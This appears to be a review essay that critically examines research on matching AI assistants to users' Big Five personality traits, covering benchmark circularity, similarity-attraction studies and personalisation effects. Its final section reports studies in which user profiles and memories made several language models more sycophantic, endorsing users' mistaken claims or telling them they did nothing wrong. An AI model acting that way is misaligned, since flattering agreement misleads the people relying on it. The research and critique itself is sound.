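Each item in the new dataset began with a trait. Gemini wrote a preference that expressed the trait, one answer that fit the preference and three that violated it, and the labels followed the two rules. A model that chooses the answer with the same trait as five earlier preferences has therefore recovered a pattern that Gemini put there. Gemini's score of 99.25% shows that it can recognise a trait in one subject and apply it to another, but not that real people with a trait have the preferences Gemini gave them, such as extraverts buying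 pit tickets.

The circularity is especially clear in one variant, where the researchers removed the text of the preferences and gave the models only the user's trait labels and the labels of each answer option. Gemini still scored 97.75% and GPT-4o-mini 97.25%, but they only had to find the option whose labels matched the user's. The PREFEVAL results are somewhat stronger evidence, since nobody wrote those preferences around traits. But the preferences are still synthetic, and the researchers labelled them by the same two rules.

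Models may also be able to guess the right answer from the options alone. Without any user preferences, three of the four models scored between 34% and 50.5%, above the 25% expected by chance. Only Gemma scored at chance, though Zhao and colleagues report 25% for a model without preferences and conclude that all four options are equally attractive to someone who knows nothing about the user. The right answer may stand out because it differs from the other three. In the festival example, the pit scores 7 for extraversion and the other options score 2. GPT-4o-mini's 97.5% with aligned preferences should therefore be compared with its 50.5% without any, not with 25%.

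Fifteen people, including doctoral students, engineers and data analysts, helped validate the dataset. Each took a Big Five test and then got 25 questions that matched their strongest trait. In the main task, they read a written preference and picked the option that fitted it best, choosing the dataset's answer 78% of the time. This task checks whether the items make sense, but not whether traits predict preferences, because anyone can tell, without knowing someone's traits, that a person who wants to be near the stage should buy the pit pass.

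The annotators agreed with one another more than with the dataset. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the 22% of answers that didn't match the dataset had been independent mistakes, kappa would have been only about 0.5. Several annotators must therefore have chosen the same non-matching option on many of those questions, so the dataset's answer may be wrong.

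Finally, the annotators said whether they preferred the official answer to the other three, and they approved it 91% of the time. This was the only step in which people with measured traits said what they wanted. But the questions came with written preferences, which could have influenced them, and nobody asked people with the opposite trait the same questions. If introverts had also approved the extraverts' official answers 91% of the time, extraversion would not predict which answer people want. A better test would ask everybody the same questions without written preferences and check whether their choices followed their trait scores.

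### What studies of real users found

The study with the most striking results is *Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It sorted 32 university students into four types using the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a simplified relative of the Myers-Briggs test, rather than the Big Five. Each student used either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which, for four tasks that ranged from analysing loan data to writing a poem. They rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

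The two models received nearly the same average rating, 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude. But "Rationals", the analytical type, rated GPT-4 higher (4.3 vs. 3.7), while "Idealists", the imaginative type, rated Claude higher (4.4 vs. 3.6). These differences are large, at 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations.

These differences are also very uncertain, because each one compares four people with four others. With each person counted as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the larger difference runs from about −0.1 to 3.0. No student used both models, so nobody expressed a preference between them. Keirsey types also put people who barely differ into separate categories. The researchers chose them because forming balanced groups from Big Five scores would have taken many more participants. Even if the pattern is real, GPT-4 and Claude differ in too many ways for a developer to know which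 difference the Idealists liked.

Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, came closer to the right test by measuring people's Big Five traits and letting them adjust a model's replies on nine qualities, such as friendliness and complexity, until they liked the result. More extraverted users preferred less friendly replies, the reverse of what mirroring would predict. More neurotic users preferred less authoritative ones. However, the researchers call the study preliminary. It had only ten users and 162 usable choices, and it tested 54 combinations of a personal characteristic and a style, two or three of which would look significant by chance alone.

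The largest study in this group is *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* by Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026). In it, 321 Japanese high-school students answered biology questions and rated feedback that GPT-5 had written in six styles. The researchers grouped the students by their Big Five scores into "social", "reserved" and "adaptable" clusters. In all three clusters, feedback that highlighted key terms did well and encouraging feedback did fairly badly.

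The reserved students, who were more neurotic and less extraverted than the others, found encouraging feedback relatively hard to understand. This is slight evidence against assuming that anxious people want reassurance, although over half of the encouraging messages didn't explain what to correct. The clusters differed significantly in how they rated feedback overall, but the tests didn't measure whether students in different clusters favoured different styles. Furuhashi and colleagues warn against concluding that people with particular personality profiles prefer particular kinds of feedback.

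Giving a model someone's traits also did little to help it write to them. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate messages encouraging them to exercise. GPT-4o wrote some of the messages using their Big Five scores and some without. The scores made no detectable difference to the ratings of individual messages. People who received a larger share of trait-based messages did rate the messages as more personal and appropriate. But the models decided when to send a message based partly on each person's situation, so those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

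What a user wants can depend on the task at least as much as on the person. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people three assistants, one extraverted, one conscientious and one neutral, all running on GPT-4.1. The table shows how much people trusted each assistant and how willing they were to rely on it.

| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
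|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a claim about a detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

A different assistant ranked first in each task. People wanted an energetic partner for the holiday, quick and direct answers about phones, and evidence about the diet. Each figure comes from only about nine people, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Participants' traits did not reliably predict how they used the assistants. Their traits were related to which assistant they trusted, but people with similar profiles didn't always prefer the same one.

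Research on other choices also suggests that traits and preferences are only modestly linked. In *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality*, 214 people picked features for a health app. Those who chose cooperating with other users were about as extraverted as the whole sample, averaging 3.0 out of 5 compared with 2.9. Schäfer and Mehlhorn's 2017 meta-analysis of nearly 30 studies, *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, found no consistent correlations between traits and taste in music, according to *Associations Between Musical Preferences and Personality* (2020). However, *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* (2018) found that people's reactions to unfamiliar music did predict their personality, mainly openness and extraversion. That study had 22,252 participants, enough to detect even a weak link.

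A modest link is not much use for predicting one person's choice. Suppose that neuroticism correlates at *r* = 0.3 with wanting a long layover, that both follow a bell curve, and that half of all travellers want the long one. An assistant that recommends it to everyone with above-average neuroticism, and the short one to everyone else, will be right with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

or about 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be right 53% of the time.

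Traits help even less when most people want the same thing. If 80% of travellers prefer the long layover and the correlation is still 0.3, the long layover remains the best guess for anyone whose neuroticism is less than 2.8 standard deviations below average. Only about one person in 400 scores lower than that, and the assistant could give everyone else the same advice without the questionnaire.

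### Asking users or learning from their choices

An assistant could instead ask Ruth whether she'd rather have 45 minutes or three hours. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the question works whatever her reason is. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements between annotators comparing models' replies come from causes such as vague requests and differences over style. When a request is vague, the assistant can ask what the user meant, whereas a trait profile only helps it guess.

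Asking people about their general preferences is less reliable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences for AI help with email to the choices they made. The correlation was only 0.11 among people comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those uncomfortable with it, so the uncomfortable group's choices tended to go against what they had said. This is a reason to ask about the case at hand, or to let people pick between two replies. It doesn't favour a personality inventory, which also relies on people describing themselves in general terms.

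A general setting can also be wrong for a particular task. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well assistants remember users' preferences, describes an earlier study in which people set a chatbot's empathy highest for conversations about wellbeing and lowest for coding. An assistant could store a separate preference for each kind of task, whereas Ruth's agreeableness score is the same for wellbeing and coding. Participants in Abukar and colleagues' study also strongly favoured choosing the style themselves or having it adapt.

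Using past choices spares the user from answering questions, and the choices record what the user did. Zhao and colleagues argue that a long history overwhelms a model and that traits could serve as a compact summary of it. Their evidence is that Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.5% when they gave it 25 mixed preferences instead of five. The difference is eight questions in 400, which could easily be due to chance. A written summary of the user's choices, as in the SynthesizeMe method, is also compact and can include details that five trait scores leave out.

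An assistant that relies on a user's past choices can offer them a narrower range of options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. When it had a description of the user based on their posts and some of their other pages, its selections covered a narrower range of topics than random picks from the same pairs. In a second study, with 348 people, an agent with access to a user's ChatGPT history chose a less varied set of films, books and podcasts than an agent with no information about them.

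An assistant guided by traits would probably have the same problem, since a profile gives it even less information and hardly changes from year to year. It would offer Ruth the long layover every time, even on a day when she wants to get home early. A trait profile is most useful for a new user, when the assistant has no past choices to learn from and asking about everything would be tiresome. Even then, the assistant should put Ruth's choice ahead of her profile as soon as she picks the 45-minute connection.

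## Whether users prefer an assistant that resembles them

Ruth might enjoy an assistant that shares her temperament even if her trait profile is a poor guide to which flight she will book. The reason to expect this is similarity-attraction, the hypothesis from social psychology that people like those who resemble them. The usual explanation is that similar people understand one another more easily and confirm one another's views. The competing hypothesis, complementarity, is that people get on best with someone who supplies what they lack, so a quiet person might enjoy a talkative one.

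### The record before language models

Experiments with computers have supported both similarity and complementarity, and some have supported neither. Rahman and Desai review this work. After the 1990s experiments with dominant and submissive computers, Nass and Lee (2001) tried synthesised voices and found that extraverted people preferred an extraverted voice. The effect was weaker with text. Isbister and Nass, however, found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own, though they wanted its personality cues to be consistent. Spagnolli and colleagues matched a text-based health assistant to each user's Big Five profile and found no significant benefit.

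Results also varied by trait. Kuhail and colleagues matched an adviser chatbot to its users on three traits. Matching on extraversion made a difference, but matching on agreeableness or conscientiousness had no strong effect. Völkel and Kaya found that agreeable people particularly liked a very agreeable chatbot, while most people, including disagreeable ones, disliked a disagreeable chatbot.

Some positive results concern outcomes other than liking. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more willing to buy when a service chatbot's extraversion matched theirs, and Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more personal information to a chatbot that was about as dominant as they were. Both outcomes may benefit the company more than the user.

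Most of these systems followed scripts, which limited how much personality they could show. Language models can hold an open conversation in almost any character, so researchers have been able to test the hypothesis again.

### A mirror and its inverse

The strongest evidence for similarity-attraction with language models comes from three experiments by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. In each, participants chatted with two versions of the same model, in random order, and then rated both. The researchers told the models to write like someone chatting with a friend. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them the aim was to find out whether they would get along with it if it were a real person.

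Participants rated six statements about each chat from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the average was their affiliation score. Three statements were about enjoying the conversation, wanting to chat again and feeling understood. The other three were about feeling similar, different or distant, with the last two reverse-scored.

The first experiment, with 89 people in the final analysis, compared an anxious version of GPT-4 with a calm one. The second, with 97 people, compared an extraverted version with an introverted one. Similarity-attraction predicts that the higher people score on a trait, the more they will like the model that shows it and the less they will like the opposite model. The table shows the correlations between people's trait scores and their affiliation scores for each model.

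| Participant's trait | Model with the trait | Model with the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The first column fits the prediction. The correlations in the second column do not differ significantly from zero, so calm people and introverts did not especially like the model that shared their trait. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are hard to convey in a short chat.

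The researchers also tested whether people's traits predicted the gap between their ratings of the two models. They report a correlation of 0.21 for extraversion and 0.22 for anxiety, but the p-value and effect size given for anxiety fit a correlation of about 0.27. With either figure, anxiety explains less than a tenth of the variation in people's preferences between the models.

Participants as a whole strongly preferred the calm model, with an average of 0.61 compared with −0.20 for the anxious one. Anxious people liked the anxious model more than calm people did. The correlation shows that the calm model's lead is smaller among more anxious people, but not whether it disappears or reverses for someone like Ruth.

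People also sent more negative messages to the anxious model than to the calm one, and the difference was larger for more anxious people. Ruth might feel understood by an anxious assistant and still have a more negative conversation with it.

Of the three experiments, the third most closely resembles how a product would match personalities. It is also the only one the researchers preregistered, which means they published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. One hundred people filled in a 44-item Big Five inventory, then each exchanged messages with two versions of GPT-4.1, one prompted with their own five scores and one with the inverse. To get the inverse, the researchers put each trait on a scale from −2 to +2 and multiplied it by −1, so Ruth's inverse would be calm, disorganised and outgoing.

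Participants affiliated more with their mirror (*d* = 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.78). *d* is the average difference between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and researchers usually call a value around 0.5 medium. Sixty-four of the 100 participants gave the mirror the higher score.

Half of the affiliation score measures whether people noticed the resemblance. A person who marks "I felt that we are similar" after talking to a model with their own personality may be noticing a real similarity without liking the model any better. Castiello and colleagues found that ratings of all six statements rose and fell together and that the total correlated at 0.89 with an established measure of connection in conversation, so the score captures more than resemblance. But their list of what improved with the mirror in the third experiment includes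 willingness to chat again and feeling understood, and omits enjoyment.

The researchers used OneReach.ai's conversational AI platform. The company funded part of the work, and one of the authors is its scientific adviser. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

### Whether the inverse is just unpleasant company

People may have preferred the mirror because the inverse was unpleasant to talk to. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so the inverse of a typical person is disagreeable and anxious. Rahman and Desai report average scores for 150 American adults whom they recruited through Prolific, the platform that supplied participants for the mirror experiment. On a scale from 1 to 5, inverting a score means subtracting it from 6:

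| Trait | Average person | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.08 | 1.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.73 | 2.27 |
| Extraversion | 2.63 | 3.37 |
| Agreeableness | 4.02 | 1.98 |
| Emotional stability | 3.48 | 2.52 |

This inverse is a little more outgoing, but it is also incurious, careless, unfriendly and nervous. Many people would prefer almost any other personality, whatever their own. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot, and they preferred the agreeable one as a teammate, though the difference was only just significant. They also judged the disagreeable chatbot to be less conscientious and much less emotionally stable.

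Several results from the mirror experiment fit this explanation. The mirror wrote more positive messages than the inverse (*d* = 1.00) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74). The preference for the mirror was also stronger among agreeable people and, in one version of the analysis, among extraverted people. If only similarity mattered, very disagreeable people should prefer a disagreeable mirror as much as very agreeable people prefer an agreeable one, whereas if only pleasantness mattered, they should prefer the inverse.

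Other results fit less well with the idea that people simply wanted pleasant company. An anxious person's inverse is calm, so on that account anxious people should have preferred the mirror less strongly. They preferred it slightly more strongly, though the trend was not significant. People with more extreme profiles also preferred the mirror more strongly, as one would expect, since someone with middling scores on every trait gets two nearly identical models. Their preference was stronger because they liked the mirror more, while their liking for the inverse hardly changed, even though a more extreme inverse should be worse company.

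The first two experiments are better evidence of similarity-attraction because everyone in them met the same two characters. An unpleasant character was unpleasant for everyone, so unpleasantness can't explain the correlation between people's preferences and their own traits. However, those correlations are modest, and neither experiment was preregistered. Similarity probably accounts for part of the preference in the third experiment, but its results can't show how much.

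The study also didn't test GPT-4.1 without personality instructions. If that model would have scored as well as the assistant matched to the user's profile, the results would show only that developers should avoid giving users an assistant with the opposite personality, which developers are unlikely to do anyway. A better design would add the unmodified model and an assistant matched to another participant's profile. If users liked an assistant matched to a pleasant stranger as much as one matched to themselves, the personality questionnaire would have added nothing.

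### Introverts and the introverted assistant

A much larger preregistered experiment found almost no benefit from matching extraversion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with GPT-5, such as taxes on the rich, space exploration or animal testing. They randomly assigned each person an extraverted or introverted version of the model, which argued for or against a proposal on that topic. Participants then rated the model's competence, warmth, persuasiveness and trustworthiness, and how satisfied they were with it.

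Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally. Introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. When Eder and colleagues combined both models in one analysis, matching personality slightly lowered ratings of competence, trust and satisfaction (standardised coefficients between −0.045 and −0.069). Matching opinions clearly raised the same ratings (0.156 to 0.218).

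This is nearly the reverse of the earlier result for extraversion. Castiello and colleagues found that extraverts liked the extraverted model more than introverts did, and that the two groups felt about the same toward the introverted one. In both studies, introverts didn't like the introverted model more than extraverts did. Where the studies differ, the larger one deserves more weight because it had ten times as many participants, the researchers had planned it to detect small effects, and its main ratings didn't measure whether the model seemed similar to the user. But each person in it met only one model and spent a few minutes arguing with it, and similarity may matter more in the friendly chats of the other study.

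Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a partner as reserved as they were. Extraverts could carry the conversation themselves, and may have found a quiet model thoughtful. People may also have got used to outgoing assistants and now expect them. The introverted model averaged only 1.27 out of 5 on an extraversion questionnaire, so it was probably much more withdrawn than most of the introverts who talked to it. A mildly reserved assistant might suit Ruth better.

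The small study with extraverted, conscientious and neutral assistants gives some support to matching. Abukar and colleagues standardized each person's extraversion and conscientiousness scores, then subtracted conscientiousness from extraversion. For each one-unit increase in this difference, trust in the extraverted assistant rose by 0.65 points relative to the conscientious one. The result was significant for trust and willingness to rely on the assistant, but not for the overall rating.

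Each of the 26 participants used the two assistants for different tasks. One person might have planned a holiday with the extraverted assistant and checked a health claim with the conscientious one, so a preference for one assistant could come partly from its task. The researchers balanced the combinations across people, which removes this problem on average but leaves a lot of noise in a sample this small.

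The assistants' replies differed in length as well as tone, averaging 146 words for the extraverted assistant and 90 for the conscientious one. People who used the conscientious assistant also wrote a larger share of the conversation. Someone who prefers the conscientious assistant may want shorter answers, which they could ask for directly.

### A moderate personality for everyone

Rahman and Desai tested how strongly an assistant should express a personality and whether that personality should match the user's. They gave 150 people up to ten minutes to plan a one-day trip to New York with GPT-4o. Fifty people used each of three versions of the assistant, which were low, medium or high on all five traits at once, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The low version was withdrawn, careless and anxious, and the high version was outgoing, organised and calm.

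The table shows the average ratings. The maximum is 5 for intelligence and humanlikeness and 7 for the others.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Humanlikeness | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The medium assistant had the highest rating on all six measures. Its median likeability rating was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the low version and 4.3 for the high one. Its lead over the low version was significant on every measure, but its lead over the high version was significant only for intelligence and likeability. Some participants called the low assistant flat, and one compared the high assistant to "a teenage cheerleader" and found it exhausting.

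To measure similarity, the researchers treated the five traits as coordinates and calculated the distance between the user and the assistant:

alignment = 1 − √[ Σₖ (*P*ₖ − *C*ₖ)² ] / √80

Here *P*ₖ is the person's score on trait *k*, from 1 to 5, and *C*ₖ is the assistant's, which is 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so alignment runs from 0 for complete opposites to 1 for a perfect match.

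Alignment correlated with all six ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for humanlikeness to 0.30 for likeability. Rahman and Desai conclude that similarity improves people's experience. But the medium assistant is fairly similar to everyone because it is in the middle of every scale. Nobody can be more than 2 points from it on any trait, so alignment with it can't fall below 0.5. A person with the sample's average scores would have an alignment of 0.80 with the medium assistant, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. Alignment would therefore correlate with the ratings even if people liked the medium assistant for reasons unrelated to their own personalities, such as its being neither flat nor gushing.

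The fairer test compares people who used the same assistant. After the researchers controlled for assistant version, alignment explained an additional 0.9% of the variation in likeability, compared with about 9% for the original correlation of 0.30. The 0.9% was not significant. Alignment added 2.5% for trust, which was barely significant, and between 1.2% and 1.8% for the other reported measures, none of which was significant. All the estimates were positive, so similarity may have a small benefit that a study of 150 people could easily miss.

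The researchers also grouped people by how well they matched their assistant, and the "Well-Aligned" group gave the highest ratings. But 77% of that group had used the medium assistant, and 98% of the group that matched worst on all traits had used the low one, so comparing these groups mostly repeats the comparison between assistants.

Ruth might do well with a moderate assistant even though her own profile isn't moderate. A developer could offer one to everybody without a questionnaire, then let people adjust it. But this experiment varied all five traits together, so it doesn't show whether she would want an assistant that is medium on every trait or, for example, one that is very organised and only moderately cheerful.

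### Effects that build up over many messages

Resemblance might also be too subtle to notice in one reply but pleasant over time. Hofer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the results of their study of exercise messages. Participants rated individual trait-based messages no better than others, but participants who received a larger share of trait-based messages gave better overall ratings on 14 of 17 measures.

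The researchers draw on communication accommodation theory, which holds that people build rapport by gradually adjusting to one another's way of speaking. They acknowledge that they chose this theory after seeing the results. Under this theory, an assistant that consistently writes in a way that suits Ruth would win her over even if no single message stood out to her.

This explanation is hard to believe given the study's data. Participants received about 26 messages each on average, and the trait-based share ranged only from 40% to 57%, or from about 10 to about 15 messages for someone who received 26. Yet the quarter of participants with the highest shares rated the messages about 0.4 points better on a seven-point scale than the quarter with the lowest. For the explanation to hold, about five extra trait-based messages would have had to raise a person's ratings of all the messages, even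 though people rated the trait-based ones no better than the rest.

Participants also rated everything in one session. They recalled five situations from the past week and, for each, read the messages that different versions of the system would have sent. They did not receive messages over weeks of real use, which would have given rapport time to develop.

Differences between people are a more likely explanation, since the researchers didn't assign the shares at random. Hofer and colleagues found that the share correlated only weakly (less than 0.15) with the personal and situational factors they measured, but an unmeasured factor could have affected both the share and the ratings. They recommend randomly assigning trait-based and ordinary messages over a longer period, which would show whether people come to like matched messages and whether any benefit wears off.

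Even a clear benefit in that trial wouldn't necessarily support similarity-attraction. The researchers gave the model a person's traits and told it to take them into account, which it could do without imitating them. For example, it could respond to a high neuroticism score by writing reassuringly.

### PAPI's test against an unmodified model

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* compares personality-matched models with an ordinary assistant. Human evaluators filled in the 120-item inventory, and the researchers used PAS to fit Llama-3-70B to each person's answers. They also fitted a second model to the reversed answers. The evaluators then compared each fitted model's replies to 300 everyday prompts with the original model's replies, without knowing which model had written which.

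| Model compared with the original | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Inverted | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the aligned model did much better than the inverted one. The comparison with the original model is more relevant to a user, and there people preferred the aligned model slightly more often. They chose its reply for 38% of prompts and the original's for 31%, and had no preference for the other 31%. Excluding ties, people chose the aligned model in 55% of comparisons.

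The account of this comparison doesn't include the number of evaluators or a significance test. If each row of the table represents 300 independent judgments, the aligned model won 114 against the original and lost 93. Tossing a coin 207 times would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the advantage could be luck. The evidence for a difference between the aligned and inverted models is stronger, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

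However, the judgments were probably not independent, because each evaluator's tastes affect every comparison that person makes. If several people each judged all 300 prompts, the additional judgments would reduce the effect of chance, but the result would still depend on those people's tastes. The paper's other human evaluation used three evaluators. If this one used a similar number, it provides little evidence about users in general.

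The inverted model has the same problem as the inverse in the mirror experiment. Reversing a typical person's answers makes a model less agreeable and less conscientious, and evaluators might dislike its replies for that reason alone. The aligned model may have had an advantage if the evaluators described themselves as helpful and organised, because PAS would then have steered it toward traits most users want in an assistant anyway. Having evaluators also judge models fitted to one another's answers would show whether they preferred their own personality or just a pleasant one.

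The inventory also captures some of a person's politics and other attitudes, so an evaluator could have preferred the aligned model because it shared some of their opinions. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, shared opinions mattered more than shared extraversion.

The paper answers "Certainly" to the question of whether a value-aligned assistant is a good assistant, but the results of this test support a narrower claim. An unknown number of people, reading replies to general questions, may have slightly preferred a model fitted to their own answers, and they clearly preferred it to a model fitted to the reverse of those answers. They judged which reply they liked, not whether its advice was right or whether it helped them finish a piece of work.

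## Agreement, echo chambers and the user's view of themselves

People who prefer a matched assistant may like it partly because it agrees with them, and agreement isn't always good for them. The worry is that an assistant matched to Ruth would share her outlook, so it would agree with her more than an ordinary assistant would and suggest fewer alternatives. Her existing tendencies would then be challenged less and grow stronger. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, using several kinds of personalisation, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

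*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* makes a version of this argument in its ethics statement, which warns of "psychological filter bubbles and echo chambers", particularly for people who score high in neuroticism or low in openness. The paper doesn't explain why these two groups are at risk, but the reasons are easy to guess. Someone low in openness seldom looks for unfamiliar ideas, and an assistant with the same trait wouldn't bring them up. An assistant matched to an anxious person would warn of the same dangers the person sees.

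Zhu and colleagues also worry that assistants matched to users with high Dark Triad scores might endorse manipulation or self-absorption. They add that long use of a matched assistant could make people, especially those with extreme scores, dependent on it and less likely to grow or adapt. They report no experiments testing these predictions.

### Resemblance and agreement

The first step is true almost by definition, because a model that reproduces Ruth's questionnaire answers also reproduces some of her attitudes. It is less clear whether the model would agree with her more often, because there are two ways to agree. A copy of Ruth would reach her opinion even if she never stated it, while a sycophantic assistant would go along with whatever she said, even if it was the opposite of her real opinion.

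Personality matching could increase the first kind of agreement and reduce the second. A disagreeable man's disagreeable assistant might share his low opinion of his colleagues, but it should also be quick to tell him he is wrong. An agreeable user's assistant is more likely to give in.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests whether language models become more sycophantic when they play agreeable characters, on the reasoning that agreeable people avoid disagreement, validate others and hold back unwelcome truths. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) draws similar expectations from research on people. Agreeable and extraverted people tend to flatter more, and neurotic people may do it to ease social anxiety. Conscientiousness could increase or decrease flattery, since some people flatter to reach a goal and others think it wrong.

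These expectations may not carry over to models. *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' descriptions of themselves do not reliably match their behaviour, so a model that rates itself as agreeable might be no more sycophantic than another. There is some evidence for a link, though. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a small Llama model toward agreeableness made it agree more often with stereotypes.

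If agreeableness drives sycophancy, the effect of matching depends on the user. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so most would get an agreeable assistant. But ordinary assistants are already agreeable, and matching them accurately to their users might make many of these assistants slightly less so.

### How profiles and memories affect agreement

More agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that the assistant should correct, qualify or resist.

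Suppose Ruth writes that 50 minutes is too short to change planes. If the airport advises allowing an hour, the assistant should agree with her. If it advises 35 minutes, the assistant should tell her that she probably has enough time. If she adds that missing a flight last year upset her badly, the assistant has nothing to correct and can simply acknowledge it. Counting all agreement as sycophancy would penalize the first and third replies, although both are good.

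To apply this distinction, the researchers labelled each claim as valid, refuted, contested, a matter of values or a personal experience that nobody else could check. A language model then rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. A reply counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, so leaving out an important objection could also count. The automatic grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 replies.

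The main test used 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. Fourteen models answered the messages with various kinds of context. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with no context.

| Context before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
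| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a fictional user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was almost the same for high-stakes messages as for medium-stakes ones. Another person's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the fit between the profile and the message. This may be partly because a matching profile makes a doubtful claim look better supported. For example, if a profile describes an experienced gardener, a model might be slower to correct that person's mistake about soil.

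Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report a large effect of what they call openness, meaning whether the user seems willing to hear disagreement. This is a property of the message, not the Big Five trait. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least receptive messages and 14.0% of the most receptive. If people low in Big Five openness also write less receptive messages, ordinary assistants may already agree with them too much.

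Because the users were fictional and the messages deliberately tempting, these figures don't show how often real assistants give in. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

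The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

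| Model | Sycophantic without context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini told about three in ten users that they had done nothing wrong when it had no memory profile, and about three in four when it had one. The exact size of each change is uncertain because the regression estimates it for students who were neither men nor liberals, and only eight of the 38 fit that description. However, gender and politics made no significant difference.

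The profile contained less information about the student than the full history, but affected three of the models much more. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information itself. Some of the effect of long histories also does not depend on the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

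In one part of the study, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini describe each student's personality, especially in conflicts, and the students rated how accurate the descriptions were. The models did not agree significantly more with the students whose personalities they described better. This doesn't support the idea that an accurate picture of someone's personality makes a model more sycophantic, but the test was limited because the students found most of the descriptions accurate, so the ratings varied little.

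The same two models explained policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Conversation history made no significant difference on average. But explanations came closer to a student's views when the model had described the student's politics more accurately. For each one-point increase in accuracy, on a five-point scale, they moved closer by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. An assistant fitted to Ruth's inventory wouldn't have to infer her politics, because one of the items is about how she votes.

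The profiles in both studies were short biographies and memories, not inventory scores. They describe what a person does, likes and believes, which gives a model much more to agree with than a score such as "Neuroticism 92 out of 120". Eder and colleagues did match people on extraversion, but they decided in advance which side the model would argue, so their experiment couldn't show whether matching made the model agree more.

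Researchers could easily test the effect of a trait profile directly by giving a model the same mistaken claims with the user's own Big Five scores, with a stranger's scores and with none. They could repeat the test with PAS, which puts no profile in the prompt. Until someone publishes such a test, the increase of 6.97 points is evidence only about biographies. The effect of a trait profile could be smaller or could depend on how agreeable the user is.

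### Fewer alternatives and firmer opinions

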